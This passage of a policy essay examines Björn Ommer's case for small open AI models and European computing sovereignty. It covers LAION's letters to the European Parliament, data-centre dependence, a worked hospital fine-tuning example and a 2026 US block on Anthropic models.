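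LAION, the non-profit that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data, defended open models in two letters to the European Parliament in 2023. The April letter, *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, responded to a draft whose open-source exemption left out foundation models, as Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* explains. The letter's named supporters include Robin Rombach, then Ommer's doctoral student, but not Ommer. Ommer is a named supporter of the September letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, which asked the Parliament to favour open models and to regulate mainly the applications built on them. He argued for the same approach at the briefing four months later.

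The September letter called open models "inherently safer" because a large community can find and fix their weaknesses, and gave the Linux operating system as an example. It added that keeping a model closed gives no lasting protection because others soon rebuild it.

The comparison with Linux works for faults that users want fixed. Most Linux users install the repair for a security hole because the hole threatens them. A person who makes fake nude pictures has no reason to install a better filter, and the community can't make that person switch to a safer version of the model.

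Both sides could later cite LAION's own data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B collection contained links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Thiel could find them because the collection was public, and nobody outside OpenAI or Google could have searched their training data in the same way. LAION took the collection down and published a cleaned version the next year, but models trained on the old collection were already on people's computers.

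The argument that others could rebuild a model is fair for one like Stable Diffusion, which cost $600,000 to train. It is weaker for a model that costs hundreds of millions, because fewer people can rebuild it and even a year's delay gives others time to prepare. LAION's April letter made some allowance for this when it proposed that researchers test the highest-risk systems in a controlled environment with strong security. An open model has to be tested before release, because fixing the next version would not remove the copies of the first that people already have.

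## Computing power and European independence

Since 2023 Ommer has recommended small open models as a way to depend less on foreign companies. Nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it, which protects a firm that fears losing its supplier. Ommer also wants Germany and Europe to build more data centres.

In his November 2023 interview with LMU, the interviewer suggested that AI users were "doubly dependent", on the data and on the computing power of the companies that process their queries. Ommer agreed. He also called the large companies gatekeepers who decide who may use their technology. That makes three dependencies:

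- **Data centres.** Most European firms rent GPUs from US companies, which can raise the price or end the service.
- **Models.** The owner of a closed model can change it, withdraw it or refuse a customer.
- **Data.** A hospital that sends patient records to a chatbot hands them over. Ommer warned that operators often reserve the right, in the small print, to train on whatever users enter.

A firm can solve one of these problems and still have the others. A German data centre can run an American model on the American owner's terms. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets US authorities demand data from a US cloud company even if the company stores it in Frankfurt. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, reports that the European Commission's plans for sovereign clouds do not fully exclude US companies.

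### Gas, water and GPUs

At the January 2024 briefing, which Science Media Center Germany transcribed, the moderator asked about a new EU plan to give start-ups money and access to supercomputers. Ommer said that GPU computing was now as important to AI as electricity and water had been to industry. Turning to gas, he said that Europeans had wanted to make political decisions about their energy supply, but that when it gets cold and dark, people soon stop talking about regulation and have to compromise. He did not name Russia, which had supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports in 2021.

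The comparison is also relevant to the AI Act, because the threat to bar a foreign provider from the European market is less credible if European firms cannot work without that provider.

Rented computing resembles gas in that the supply has to arrive every day, but a firm that owns its chips can keep using them. If Nvidia stopped deliveries tomorrow, the chips already in Europe would run for years, and the embargo would mainly prevent growth. But gas was easier to replace. Germany found other sellers within about a year, at great cost, whereas Nvidia's main competitors are also American. Europe has some leverage, since makers of advanced chips need machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

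Ommer pointed out in 2023 that the US had already banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. US allies can face export limits too. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports that covered Poland, Portugal and several other EU members, but not Germany. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

### How fast can Europe build?

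Ommer told LMU that Germany needed a centralised computing infrastructure and should expand its data centres quickly. At the briefing, he warned that large European projects take a very long time, while companies were already establishing themselves in the market. He also warned that not just any supercomputer would do, because AI needs a specific kind of computer.

Europe has done better at building the right kind of computer than at building it quickly. Jupiter, the supercomputer in Jülich, has 24,000 AI chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia wants to anchor itself in the European AI world*, and NVIDIA expects researchers to train language models with over 100 billion parameters on it. But Jupiter opened in September 2025, more than three years after the EU chose Jülich as the site in June 2022. The EU plan that Ommer discussed in January 2024 led to a network of "AI factories", public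 computing centres that also advise users. Faye (2026) reported in *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in* that the Stuttgart factory was still trying to win over start-ups and small firms in November 2026, with personal support and a promise of no lock-in. The support may address Hacker's complaint that start-ups often had to spend a grant on somebody to administer it.

Deutsche Telekom was faster, taking six months from idea to launch for a centre with up to 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the company's own announcement, *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe* (Schindera). This was partly because Telekom renovated an existing data centre in Munich. New sites in Europe's main data centre markets wait an average of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection, according to a report quoted by Euronews (2026), and Frankfurt has effectively stopped new connections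 until at least 2030. The decision to build quickly that Ommer asked for would not shorten the wait for a connection.

Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025), in a paper for the Berlin think tank KIRA, write that Germany also has little AI computing capacity by international standards and that this deepens its dependence on other states. According to Telekom, the new centre adds about 50% to Germany's AI computing power, which implies that the whole country previously had the equivalent of some 20,000 such chips. By comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips, mostly of the slower previous generation, at a single site in Memphis in 2025.

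Patrick Glauner, the AI professor from Deggendorf, considers capital, entrepreneurship and better conditions for business more important than computing power. He said so in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert statements on a government deal with Nvidia. His view reasonably qualifies Ommer's comparison with water, since a public data centre is of little use to a start-up that cannot pay its developers.

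### A hospital with its own model

Small open models are meant to reduce the need for all this. Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts discharge letters from patient records. It could send every record to an American chatbot. On Ommer's plan it would do the following instead:

1. It downloads an open model with 27 billion parameters. The developer has already trained the model on 14 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. (These are the figures for Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025.)
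2. It buys a server with two GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 54 gigabytes.
3. It collects 20,000 old records together with the letters doctors wrote, about 3,000 tokens per case, and fine-tunes the model by going through them three times.
4. Doctors test the result, and the hospital runs it on its own server. No record leaves the building.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter and token, so the fine-tuning needs

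6 × 27 × 10^9 × 1.8 × 10^8 ≈ 2.9 × 10^19 operations,

or one night on the two chips. The original training took about 78,000 times as much. Ommer's claim that the expensive part has to happen only once is therefore correct by a wide margin, at least until the hospital wants a better model.

The hospital has solved the data problem and no longer rents a data centre. It still depends on others for several things:

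| What the hospital needs | Supplier | If the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | The hospital | Does not apply |
| The original model | Google | The downloaded copy keeps working |
| Better models later | Google or a competitor | The hospital keeps an ageing model |
| Chips | Nvidia | The server runs until it breaks |
| Software for the chips | Nvidia | It keeps working, but without security fixes |

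It also needs people who can do the work, and a small hospital may have none. Several hospitals could share a regional computing centre, which would combine Ommer's two remedies, small models and central infrastructure. When the LMU interviewer objected that users of small models were still not completely independent, Ommer called this the crux of the matter and pointed to the central infrastructure, where firms could adapt AI to their own needs.

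Stable Diffusion had similar dependencies. The model card that Ommer's group published with the code lists Amazon Web Services as the cloud provider for Stability AI's computing and the eastern US as the region. The 2022 licence let companies of any size use the model commercially for free, but in 2024 Stability AI began requiring companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a licence for its newer models. Users could keep the old version but had no right to later ones on the same terms.

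### Did Ommer change his mind?

In May 2026 Lüber asked Ommer whether Germany was unable to meet AI's growing demand for computing capacity. Ommer conceded that Germany may be poorly placed in the race for more power and better chips, but he did not think it had to join. He saw its strengths in industrial AI. He said that a system that works in a factory needs specific data and expert knowledge, and that German industry has both.

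His statement on the Nvidia deal, five months after the interview, suggests that he had not retreated from his position in 2023, when he wanted data centres quickly so that Germany would not miss the exponential growth of AI. He wrote that anyone who wants to shape AI independently must be able to run powerful computing infrastructure themselves. He called the deal a necessary bridge, because shutting out the best available chips would also deprive Europe of the chance to develop its own AI. In his view, Europeans should control the operation, data and use of the machines even if the chips are American, while they build up other hardware suppliers and their own expertise.

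So he distinguishes between having enough computing power and having the most. He already held this position in 2023, when he said his group was not taking part in the scaling race. But his ambition for Europe has changed. In January 2024 he said that generative AI had forced much of the competition to start over and gave Europe a chance to recover what it had lost in IT. By October 2026 he wanted Europe to choose its field carefully, because the most advanced language models cost far more to train, run and secure than models for other kinds of data.

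In between, he gave the opening keynote at the re:publica conference. The Bavarian research institute bidt dates the keynote to 26 May 2025. The abstract published by re:publica announced a "new mindset" for sovereignty and raised the question of how generative AI could become a common good that everyone can afford. MCML's *Björn Ommer Delivers Keynote at re:publica 2025* (2025) confirms the emphasis on mindset. Neither source explains who would pay for this. His comparison with water suggests a public utility, but he is not on record as proposing one.

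He has not put a number on "enough" either. A rough calculation shows why the distinction makes sense. Suppose all 10,000 chips in Telekom's centre were Nvidia's B200, which performs up to 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, and that they reached 40% of that speed:

| Training run | Operations | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's fine-tuning | 2.9 × 10^19 | 3 seconds |
| Stable Diffusion | 7 × 10^22 | 2 hours |
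| A model like Gemma 3 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3 days |
| The AI Act's line for systemic risk | 10^25 | 13 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 | 21 months |

These times leave out failed runs and experiments, and Telekom's customers will not give up the whole centre for one model. Germany can still train a useful open model on its existing hardware, but it cannot keep up with the largest American companies, whose models have advanced since Grok 4.

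Even if Germany stays out of the race, its computing needs will not stay small, because training is only part of the demand. If every hospital and factory uses AI all day, running the models may take more computing power than training them. Ommer also told Lüber that video models would be particularly important as the basis for robotics. Video needs a lot of computing power.

### Do bigger models still get better?

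Ommer preferred small models partly on technical grounds. He told LMU in 2023 that AI was at an inflection point and that more computing power and data alone were no longer making models more intelligent.

His four former co-authors soon published evidence against this for image generators. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Esser, Kulal and colleagues trained models of different sizes up to 8 billion parameters, roughly nine times the size of the first Stable Diffusion. The larger models made better pictures, with no sign of the improvement levelling off.

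Language models have also kept improving. Developers have trained them with much more computing power since 2023, but they have also improved their methods, for example by training models to reason step by step before they answer. The gains therefore do not come from size alone, which is consistent with the word "simply" in Ommer's claim. But the results for image generators are not consistent with an inflection point at which increasing size stops improving results.

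A clever method also helps the owner of a large data centre at least as much as a university. Latent diffusion reduced the computing power needed to generate images, and companies used the freed capacity to build larger image generators. Small models can therefore improve quickly and still remain behind larger ones.

### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Rundschau Online's *USA blockieren Top-KI* (2026) described this as a block on non-US citizens and quoted Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, who wanted digital sovereignty to be among the top political priorities. In *Sperrung der KI-Modelle von Anthropic*, Bergt (2026) urged Europe to take the move very seriously. The US government then relented, and the models returned on 1 July.

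Ommer had warned about this kind of political risk, but his warnings mostly concerned data centres, and this ban affected access to models. A data centre full of GPUs in Jülich could not have run a model that Anthropic was not allowed to provide. The ban would have had no effect if the hospital in the example had used an open model.

Other users would have had a harder time. One of the withdrawn models belonged to Anthropic's Mythos line, which had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *US-Sperre für KI-Software löst Sorgen in Digitalbranche aus* (2026). A bank that searches its own systems for such flaws wants the best model available, because attackers may have it too. The best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and they come from China. A bank that switches to one gets a less capable model and still relies on a foreign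 developer for the next version.

In a strategy of September 2026, former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, economists Philippe Aghion and Monika Schnitzer, and others differed from Ommer in calling for Europe to have computing capacity at the frontier. Schnitzer also co-wrote the KIRA paper, so the two documents are not independent. German and EU policy is closer to Ommer. Economics minister Katherina Reiche said in *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026) that Germany would probably not win the race in large language models but was well placed in industrial AI. Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission, too, now favours industrial use over developing its own top models. The Commission has not given up on frontier research altogether, and has selected a new European laboratory, which includes Ommer's research centre MCML, to pilot such research.

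The best argument for the frontier strategy comes from Ommer's own account of small models. He told LMU that large models were indispensable at first, because a model has to be trained on a great deal of data before anyone can adapt it and scale it down. Somebody therefore has to keep training general models and releasing them for free. Mostly Chinese and American companies do this now, and they can stop if they or their governments choose.

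Europe could protect itself against this without matching the largest American data centres. It would need to regularly train and publish a good general model, which could be a year behind the best. A German project called SOOFI is due to release a European open-source model soon. Such a model should be enough for discharge letters and most factory work, but not for the bank. If the most capable models become decisive for defence or research, Ommer's choice of field will look too modest.
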